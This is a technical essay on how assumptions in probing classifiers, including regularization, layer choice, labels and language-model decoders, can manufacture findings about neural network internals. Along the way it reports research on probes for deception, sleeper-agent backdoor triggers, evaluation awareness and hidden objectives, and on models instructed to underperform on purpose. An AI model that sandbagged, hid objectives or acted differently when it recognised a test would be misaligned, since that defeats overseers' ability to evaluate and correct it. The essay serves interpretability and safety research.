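# How assumptions built into probes can manufacture findings about model internals

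## What is a probe, and what does it assume?

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen property of a text from the internal activations of a neural network. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or about the network's situation, such as whether it is being tested or used by a real user. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the network. If the probe then predicts the property well on new examples, they conclude that the activations carry information about it.

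*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to about 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. AI safety researchers have since used it to look for deception, hidden backdoors and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model's activations give them a second source of evidence besides its written answers, which may mislead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run safety tests in which it inhibits a model's internal representations of evaluation awareness.

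Belinkov writes the score of a probing experiment as a function of the probe, the probe's labelled data, the network, and the network's training data. The analyst chooses the probe and its labelled data, and these choices introduce most of the assumptions.

### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes the tokens through a stack of layers and computes a vector of numbers at each layer and token position. That vector is the activation. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each activation holds 8,192 numbers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each layer adds its output to the vector that it receives:

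activation at layer ℓ = activation at layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output

In each layer, the attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part transforms each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, which most probes of language models read from. Because the stream is a sum, information from an early layer can remain there after the network no longer uses it.

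A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results: s = w·h + b, where s is the score, h the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Logistic regression, a common way to find them, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), and looks for the weights that make the correct labels most probable. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, many sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly. Analysts therefore add regularization, a penalty that favors some weights over others that fit equally well. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for instance, training minimizes the prediction error plus α times the sum of the squared weights, where α sets the strength of the penalty. Such a penalty acts as a prior, a probability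 distribution over weights that the analyst assumes before seeing the data.

A difference-of-means direction needs no such fitting. The analyst subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean activation of the positive ones and uses the result as w.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and logistic regression returned w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Input A has the activation (1.0, 0.5), so its score is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73. Input B has the activation (0.5, 1.5), so its score is 1.0 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1.0, which gives a probability of 0.27. This probe ranks A above B. Suppose also that the average activation in the same training data is (1.0, 0.9) for positive examples and (0.0, 0.1) for negative ones. The difference-of-means direction is then (1.0, 0.8), which gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 1.7, so this probe ranks B above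 A. Both calculations are correct, but the rankings differ because logistic regression takes account of how the two numbers vary together within each group, and the difference of means ignores it.

Analysts test a probe on held-out examples, which weren't used to fit it, because a probe can memorize its training labels. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and they labeled the true statements as lies. On ordinary true and false statements, the probe's AUROC was about 0.28, roughly what one would expect if it had learned the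 labels in reverse.

A probe can also have a high AUROC but miss most of what it is meant to detect. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the falsifying runs.

### From question to headline

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, asked whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct internally distinguishes evaluation from deployment. They first built six training sets of contrasting texts. The simplest pairs ask the model whether it is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and differ only in whether the assistant's answer is "Yes" or "No". The researchers balanced the answer letters A and B so that the letter alone would not predict the label.

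They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each training set at each of the 80 layers, giving 480 probes. To score a new prompt, they applied the probe at every token and averaged the results. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on one part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of models' knowledge of their own circumstances. The six selected probes scored between 0.642 and 0.829 on that same benchmark, which they also used to set the threshold for calling a prompt "test-like".

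Picking the best of 80 layers partly selects for luck, so the winner's score on the examples used to pick it tends to be too high. However, Nguyen and colleagues also compared the probe they took forward with baselines. It scored 0.816, against 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. They also tested their probes on other collections of benchmark questions and real user requests.

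Finally, the researchers ran the chosen probe on four sets of prompts that test models for deception. It classified 100% of one set as test-like, 94.2% and 80.6% of two others, and 37% of the last. They concluded that current safety evaluations "already appear artificial or inauthentic to models", which goes well beyond what the percentages establish. They also noticed that the prompts classified as test-like often had more structure and formatting, and that they included maths questions from real users. The probe would produce much the same percentages if its direction responded to the look of a benchmark question rather than to being tested.

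Ying and colleagues probed the same network for truthfulness, and chose differently at nearly every step.

| Choice | Nguyen and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | Six sets contrasting testing with deployment, or one answer with another | True and false statements of five types, plus two sets of lies |
| Labels | Which context or answer the text contains | Whether the statement is true; for sycophancy, whether the model dropped its own answer to agree with the user |
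| Token position and pooling | Trained on chosen tokens, scored on the mean over all tokens | Mean over the tokens of the assistant's reply |
| Layer | 23 or 24 for the four best probes | 33, after a search of every fifth layer |
| Probe class (the functions a probe may use) | Linear, by difference of means | Linear, by logistic regression |
| Penalty | None to set | α = 10^−4, from six candidates |
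| Metric | AUROC, then accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC |
| Rule for picking the best | Highest AUROC on one benchmark | Highest average AUROC across types of truth |

A specification is one complete set of these choices. The last row usually gets too little attention. Ying and colleagues first fixed logistic regression with α = 1 and searched for good layers, then compared probe types and token positions at the five best layers, and finally tuned the penalty. They did not try most combinations, and a search in another order might have ended at a different probe.

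These choices can change scores substantially. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports 24 runs on one task that varied only the probe's architecture, the layer, and whether the probe read one layer or three adjacent ones. AUROC ranged from 0.810 to 0.972. Token position also mattered in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks when it read the position just before the model began to reason. At positions deeper into the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two of the four benchmarks.

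### Four claims behind one score

Belinkov found authors treating a good score as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information, often without defining the terms. At least four different claims can hide behind the same number:

1. The property can be decoded from the activations.
2. It is easy to decode.
3. The network uses it.
4. It is a belief or goal of the network.

A held-out score above a sensible baseline supports the claim that something correlated with the labels can be decoded. It is less certain that this is the property the analyst had in mind. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may rely on the identity of each word, and get the category right only because particular words tend to belong to particular categories. In the extreme case, called aliasing, two candidate properties have the same labels on all the training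 data, so the analyst can't determine from that data which one the probe reads.

Decoding is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a direction from "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. The direction picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, so it worked as an alarm for that model. But they thought many other directions would also have separated triggered from untriggered activations, because the two groups were so far apart. The score is therefore weak evidence that this direction represents the model's recognition of danger.

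How easy a property is to decode always depends on the class of probe. If a linear probe succeeds, the property is linearly accessible, but calling it "easy" to decode still requires a comparison, such as with another property or the same property at another layer. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

To show that the network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into thousands of learned components, then ranked the components by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing components that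 ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared probing, which reads a direction in the activations, with steering, which adds the direction to them to change behaviour. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means than probing did. Nguyen and colleagues told their model to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, then steered with their evaluation-awareness probes and recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence added to the prompt recovered 83%. They suspect that the model does not use these representations when it underperforms, but a failed intervention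 cannot settle this, because a network may hold the same information in several places.

Calling the property a belief or a goal adds a claim about its role. A belief should track what the network takes to be true across contexts and inform what it does, and a goal should steer its behaviour toward some outcome. Training labels do not establish either role, because they record whether a statement is true, while the network might represent what people commonly say or what the user expects to hear.

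### Manufactured findings

A finding is manufactured if it appears where researchers know the property is absent, or if it reverses or disappears under a different but equally defensible specification. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of the first kind, in which a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews from a network with random weights.

A result from Ying and colleagues is an example of a finding that vanishes. They studied sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes the probe direction for sycophantic lying less similar to the direction for other kinds of falsehood. In the two Qwen models they tested, this drop in similarity appears when the penalty α is 1 but not when it is 10^−4. They disclose this in an appendix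 and report no such dependence for their three Llama models. Both penalties are defensible, since their own tuning had selected 10^−4 and an earlier study of deception probes had used 1. The Qwen part of the result therefore meets the definition.

The conclusion may still be true, but it is not identified, meaning that it can't be determined from the data without also assuming a particular penalty.

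Deciding which specifications are "equally defensible" requires judgement. A reasonable standard is that a competent analyst could have justified the specification before seeing the result. For example, almost any truth probe would fail if it read the activation at the first word of a statement, before the network had processed the rest, so that failure shouldn't count against the probe. Many cases are less clear, and people will disagree about them.

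Ordinary sampling error arises because the test examples are a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Four times as many examples roughly halve it. Disagreement between specifications may not shrink at all. In the two-number example above, even with unlimited data of the same kind, logistic regression could stay at (2, −1) and the difference of means at (1.0, 0.8), with A ahead of B under one and behind it under the other. More data of the same kind doesn't resolve aliasing either. If every true statement in a training set is also one that most people believe, adding a million more such statements won't help us tell whether the probe reads truth or popularity. Adding a few hundred true statements that most people don't believe might.

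## How does the type of probe change what is found?

More data cannot settle which type of probe to use. Most probes in safety research are linear, but researchers have also used small neural networks and, more recently, whole language models. A more flexible probe can find information that a linear one misses. It can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's internals, and a high score alone does not show which has happened.

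In 2019 and 2020, researchers who study grammar in language models argued over how simple a probe should be. One side wanted simple probes because if a probe is linear, meaning it can only compute weighted sums, the network must already have done anything more complicated that the task requires. Linear probes also suit transformers, because the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer start by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so the next layer can pick up in a single step a property that lies along a direction. The other side replied that a restricted probe would miss anything that no weighted sum can recover.

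### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the first side a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for each word in its context, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, because the researchers made them up afterwards. A probe can only succeed by recognizing each word from its vector and memorizing the tag that goes with it. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

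selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The multilayer probes have one hidden layer, which computes many weighted sums and sets the negative ones to zero before the probe combines them. With 1,000 hidden units, such a probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random tags, so its small advantage on the real tags could come from memorizing words. Dropout, a popular form of regularization that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, didn't reduce this memorization, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did. The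 linear probe also memorized a good deal.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was 26.0 and 31.4, respectively. Hewitt's essay on the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, suggests that words are easier to identify in the first layer because it is closer to the input, which would give its probes an advantage unrelated to grammar. Hewitt adds that the numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

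The control catches only one kind of shortcut, and it works because the same words recur in the training and test data. Whole statements usually don't recur, so if an analyst gave each statement in a truth dataset a random label, every probe would score at chance on new statements, however flexible it was. For the control to work here, the analyst would have to attach the random labels to something that repeats, such as the topic or the sentence template.

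### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the restriction to simple probes. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and an activation R, which is the amount by which seeing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it, because the probe's average prediction loss equals H(T | R) plus an error term that is never negative. The error term shrinks as the probe's probabilities approach the true ones. Apart from sampling error, then, a probe can only underestimate the information the activation carries about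 the label, and the best-performing probe comes closest.

For English part-of-speech tags, for example, H(T) was 3.61 bits. The best probe that Pimentel and colleagues found for BERT, another early language model, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations hold at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would have lowered that estimate to 3.11 bits, and the 0.27-bit drop would be due to the probe. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the tags or the probe has "just learned the task", since a probe can't learn to predict tags from activations that hold no information about them.

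The same reasoning implies that if no two texts produce exactly the same activations, the activations hold exactly as much information about the label as the text does, whatever the network has learned. A network computes its activations R from the input text S by a fixed calculation, which cannot add information about the label T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If each text produces different activations, one could in principle work backwards from the activations to the text, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R) and the two quantities are equal.

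A perfect probe would measure how well the label can be predicted from the text. It would give the same result for any network that represents different inputs differently, which usually includes a network with random weights. Similarly, Hewitt points out in an essay that we don't say a camera has learned to classify images just because someone can train a network to label its photographs.

This holds even for labels that seem to concern only the network, such as whether it is about to lie. Anyone with the text and a copy of the network could compute the activations, so in this technical sense the text already contains all the information in them. Mutual information doesn't measure how much computation is needed to extract that information. People who ask whether a network "represents" something usually care about this, because the network has only a limited number of layers in which to use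 the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this point and recommend that researchers find a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

Their experiments also show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT can't hold less information about the tags than fastText. But in six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT's estimated advantage was zero or slightly negative, even though they had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They blame the limited training data. In practice, the "strongest probe" is the strongest one an analyst found, so it also depends on the analyst's choices.

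Pimentel and colleagues also criticized control tasks. They argued that the ideal probe for random word labels is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorizing, even though knowing individual words is part of knowing a language. They preferred to keep the real labels and compare the activations with a degraded version, such as one vector per word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later argued that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as they are randomized.

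Whether to use a simple or a powerful probe depends on its purpose. A probe used as an alarm only has to work on new data, so the most powerful one is suitable. A claim that the network has organized its activations around a property needs some account of how much the probe's own computation contributed to the result.

### Measuring ease of extraction

In 2020 Voita and Titov proposed measuring that work by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One version sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without any predictions. Both sides then train the same probe on it, use the probe's predictions to compress the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label.

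Suppose an analyst sends 1,000 yes-or-no labels for each of two properties, with these costs:

| Labels | Property A, bits per label | Property B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 230 bits | 370 bits |

By the last block the probe predicts both properties equally well, so comparing final scores would show no difference. The totals differ because the probe needed more examples to learn B. Labels that a probe has to memorize word by word also tend to take more examples to learn.

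The total still depends on the probe class and the training method. For a Bayesian probe that averages its predictions over all weights, the total is the negative log of the Bayesian evidence, a standard quantity for comparing models.

In 2020, Pimentel and a different group of colleagues also proposed reporting a whole curve. The analyst trains many probes, plots accuracy against complexity, and keeps those that no other probe beats on both. Hewitt and Liang's results can illustrate this, with accuracy on random labels as the measure of complexity. For part-of-speech tags, accuracy rises only from 97.0% for a probe that gets 64.0% on the random labels to 97.5% for one that gets 93.4%. For a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on, it rises from 90.4% to 94.7% as accuracy on the random labels goes from 73.7% to 93.5%. An analyst who probes only for tags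 could use almost any of these probes and reach the same conclusion. On the harder task, the choice of probe changes accuracy by more than four points, and the analyst can't tell from the curve whether the extra points come from grammatical structure or from memorization.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known case in which the type of probe changed a conclusion is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did well but linear ones did poorly, so the network appeared to store the board in a nonlinear form. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked.

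Some arithmetic shows why. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the piece is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Their product, m = c × t, is +1 when the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Multiplying both sides by t gives c = m × t, because t × t = 1.

Suppose the network represents m along one direction and t along another. A linear probe can read m directly, but it can't read colour, because colour is the product of m and t and no weighted sum can compute it. The black cases are (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so the difference-of-means vector is zero. If the four cases are equally common, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units to read colour, because the absolute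 value |m + t| is 2 for every black piece and 0 for every white one.

The activations were the same in both studies. The probe failed only when it was linear and its labels were colours, so the "nonlinear" finding depended on both choices. Testing more games wouldn't have corrected the finding, but testing only positions with black to move would have hidden the failure, because "black" and "mine" are then the same label.

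A lie detector could have the same problem. If a network represented "this statement is true" along one direction and "my answer affirms it" along another, then "my answer is a lie" would depend on the product of the two. A linear probe for lies could fail even though both features were easy to read.

Better labels won't necessarily turn every nonlinear finding into a linear one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points to small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are plainly nonlinear. However, it reports no known pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation has been shown to play a causal role. Relabelling also needs limits, because an analyst who tries enough labellings may eventually find one that a linear probe can read. The labels "mine" and "yours" are a reasonable choice for Othello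 because the rules are the same for both players, so a network predicting the next move mostly needs to know whose pieces are whose.

### Unrestricted maps can match almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions need the same kind of assumption as probes, even though interventions test what the network does with its activations.

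Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. In one task used to study it, the network completes a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone, so the answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm would first work out whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then use the order to choose a name. To test whether the network implements this algorithm, the analyst takes the activations from two sentences and converts each into a new vector with an invertible function called an alignment map. Some entries of the new vector are supposed to hold the order of the names. The analyst copies those entries from the second vector into the first, converts the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change just as the algorithm's would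 if it were given the second sentence's name order. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which this happens, and the analyst trains the alignment map to maximize it.

Earlier work mostly used linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
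2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The argument of Pimentel and colleagues also depends on the second assumption, that an activation identifies its input. If it does, a complicated enough map can produce the algorithm's answers itself, roughly like a lookup table. It can recognize both sentences, find the answer that the algorithm would give, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

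Sutter and colleagues trained maps because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. For the names task, they used Pythia, a family of small open language models. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't meet the fifth assumption. The largest Pythia model they tested began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

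The choice of map also changed where the intermediate results appeared to be in a small network that compares pairs of inputs. With linear maps, they seemed accessible in the early layers and much less so in the third. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers.

For one algorithm, however, which simply copies the first input, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map, perhaps because the nonlinear map was still too small. More importantly, a map trained on the names task failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. Testing on held-out sentences with familiar names in new combinations hadn't revealed this problem. Anyone who uses a flexible map should therefore hold out whole categories of content as well as individual examples.

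Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the maps' accuracy rose as the network learned the task, but they say they can't justify this preference formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, so these maps too may have supplied part of the answer.

### Language models as probes

The most flexible probes now in use are language models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models ("oracles") to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. In one demonstration, the other model had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle named the word.

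A decoder that is itself a language model has billions of weights and a strong prior, learned from its training text, over which answers are likely. A correct answer may reflect something the target model computed. But the decoder may also have recovered the input text from the activations, which researchers call text inversion, or produced the answer from its training alone.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared a decoder trained to read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with the same model given only the text. Both averaged 64% on six kinds of facts, such as the currency of a country. With a second model, Ministral-8B, the decoder scored 61% and the text alone 68%. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a decoder reads the target model's knowledge.

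The researchers then taught a target model about invented people with invented attributes, which the decoder couldn't have known. The target learned the facts, but both decoding methods scored zero on every attribute. They also did the reverse, teaching the facts to the decoder but not to the target. A decoder that reported only what was in the target should have failed, but the trained one gave the answer it had been taught in 12 to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain the lower figures, though probably not the highest.

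Other results are more favourable. The conference version of *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles recovered biographical facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a target model and that didn't appear in the input text. Li and colleagues trained their decoder on a single question-and-answer dataset, and Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training data consistently helped. The failures may therefore reflect the limits of particular decoders more than those of the whole approach.

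Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, held the text constant. They gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and collected 54 short passages of its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in either condition. When given the activations from each passage in both conditions, the oracle gave the same classification for 53 of the 54 passages. This suggests that it relied on the words, although the activations at those positions may not have held the difference between conditions in an accessible form. In another test, they asked an oracle what a Chinese model was concealing about politically sensitive topics, and it sometimes revealed more when they gave it no activations.

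The same researchers did find some signal. When they steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

A decoder's prior can also hide information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that some oracles answer "No" to most yes-or-no questions. On a test for sycophancy, one such oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, but ranking the cases by how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.83. For open questions, they recommend asking several times and keeping only the answers that most samples agree on. On a secret-word task this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it meant discarding about four-fifths of the items. Agreement filters out random errors but may not remove a consistent bias. In an arithmetic test by Jakkli and colleagues, the numbers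 10 and 12 came up for every problem, regardless of the true answer. Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on several narrow tasks, but these oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

One response is to separate reading an activation from answering questions about it. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to reconstruct the input text from an activation and had a second model answer questions from the reconstruction alone. This recovered the text's general meaning up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier decoder, and anyone can inspect the reconstruction. However, the reconstructing model has a prior too, and the method is designed to recover the input, which the analyst usually already has.

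Natural language autoencoders, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), check a description of an activation by trying to rebuild the activation from it. One language model writes the description, and a second does the rebuilding. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Both models first learn from summaries written by Claude, and these summaries act as a prior.

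*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes what happens when that prior is bad. In one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, every starting summary ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, since it took up space and didn't help the reconstruction. In another, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal one's claims were plausible. The reconstruction objective could evidently remove wasted words from the prior, but it left much of the rest undetermined. One likely reason is that nearly all the false summaries still correctly quoted the last word of the text, which seems to matter most for rebuilding the activation. Because a good overall score can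 hide false statements, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) assesses faithfulness one claim at a time.

Larger autoencoders do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about its details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also have evidence that the descriptions can reflect something the model uses. They took a description of a half-finished poem, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere. They then converted the edit into a change in the activations, which altered the model's rhyme about half the time.

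They also used the method to look for evaluation awareness that didn't appear in the model's output. Descriptions mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned it. On internal coding sessions the rate was 4%. Part of the gap between evaluations and coding sessions could arise because a decoder can recover the text of an evaluation and infer from it that the model is being tested. Steering is a better test because it changes the activations directly. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness made such descriptions more common, and subtracting it made them rarer. This is evidence that the descriptions respond to the activations, but it doesn't establish what the model believed without steering.

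In an audit of a model with a hidden objective, an autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations sometimes named the fabricated study that researchers had trained the model on. But the researchers had built the autoencoder from a copy of that model, so its weights already held knowledge of the study. Giving the autoencoder activations from a model that had never seen the study would help show whether the name came from the activations or from the decoder.

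## What does regularization decide when the data do not?

A language model used as a decoder gets its prior from its training text. A linear probe also has a prior, which the analyst sets, often unintentionally, by choosing a regularization penalty.

### Penalties as priors

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given the data is proportional to the probability of the labels given those weights, multiplied by the prior probability of the weights. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

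−log P(w | data) = prediction loss − log P(w) + constant

Without a penalty, logistic regression minimizes only the prediction loss, which is the sum of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Adding a penalty is therefore equivalent to finding the most probable weights given the training examples, under a prior whose negative logarithm equals the penalty, apart from a constant.

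An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance v, −log P(w) is the sum of w²/(2v) plus a constant, so an L2 penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. An L1 penalty adds up the weights' absolute values and corresponds to a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero. If that prior has scale b, −log P(w) is the sum of |w|/b plus a constant. *A Robust Bayesian Analysis of Variable Selection Under Prior Ignorance* (Basu, Troffaes and Einbeck, 2022) credits the Laplace prior to Robert Tibshirani, who proposed the L1 method called the lasso. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2021) applies the same reasoning to probes and treats choosing a regularization scheme as choosing a prior.

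Scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* is a standard Python tool for fitting such probes. According to its documentation, with an L2 penalty it minimizes the prediction loss plus the sum of w²/(2C), where the user can set C. This penalty matches the Gaussian formula, with C as the prior variance. The default is an L2 penalty with C = 1, so an analyst who keeps the defaults assumes that each weight probably lies between −2 and 2. With an L1 penalty, C is the scale of the Laplace prior. From version 1.10, the library replaces C with alpha, which equals 1/C.

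Other programs average the loss over the n training examples instead of summing it. A penalty of α times the sum of squared weights then corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(2αn), so the same α implies a tighter prior in a larger dataset. Two studies that both report α = 1 may therefore have used very different priors.

Few analysts would endorse these priors as statements of belief. Suppose an analyst standardizes the 8,192 numbers in each Llama-3.3-70B activation, rescaling each to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the training set. The squares of the numbers in an activation then add up to 8,192 on average. With the default C = 1, the prior implies a typical score of about √8,192, or 90, in either direction. A score that large corresponds to a probability indistinguishable from 0 or 1, so a typical probe drawn from this prior would be almost certain about every text. *Probing and Steering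 for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty of λ = 10 on standardized activations, copying the settings of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. If λ means the same as scikit-learn's alpha, a typical score for activations of this size would still be about 29.

Analysts usually choose the penalty that predicts best on held-out data. That works for a probe used as an alarm, but it can't show what the weights should be in directions that appear in neither the training data nor the held-out data. With 300 training examples and 8,192 numbers per activation, at least 7,892 independent directions are perpendicular to every training activation. Moving the weights along any of them leaves every training score unchanged. An L2 probe's component in each of these directions is exactly zero, because any other value would increase the penalty without improving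 the fit. A full Bayesian analysis would leave the component with its prior mean of zero and prior variance of C. The zero therefore reflects a lack of data, although in the fitted probe it looks the same as evidence that the direction is irrelevant.

### An example with two inputs

Let z be the concept that a probe is meant to detect, and let s be a confound, some other property that happens to go with it. Both are +1 or −1. The activation has two numbers, z and 10s, so the confound has ten times the spread. In the training data s always equals z, and the probe must output z exactly. Its weights then have to satisfy

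w₁ + 10w₂ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the training data, and the L2 penalty selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, (1/101, 10/101). For a training example with z = 1, the concept z contributes 1/101 to the score and the confound s contributes 100/101, or about 99% of the total. When the two disagree, with z = 1 and s = −1, the score is (1 − 100)/101, or about −0.98, nearly the opposite of the intended output of 1.

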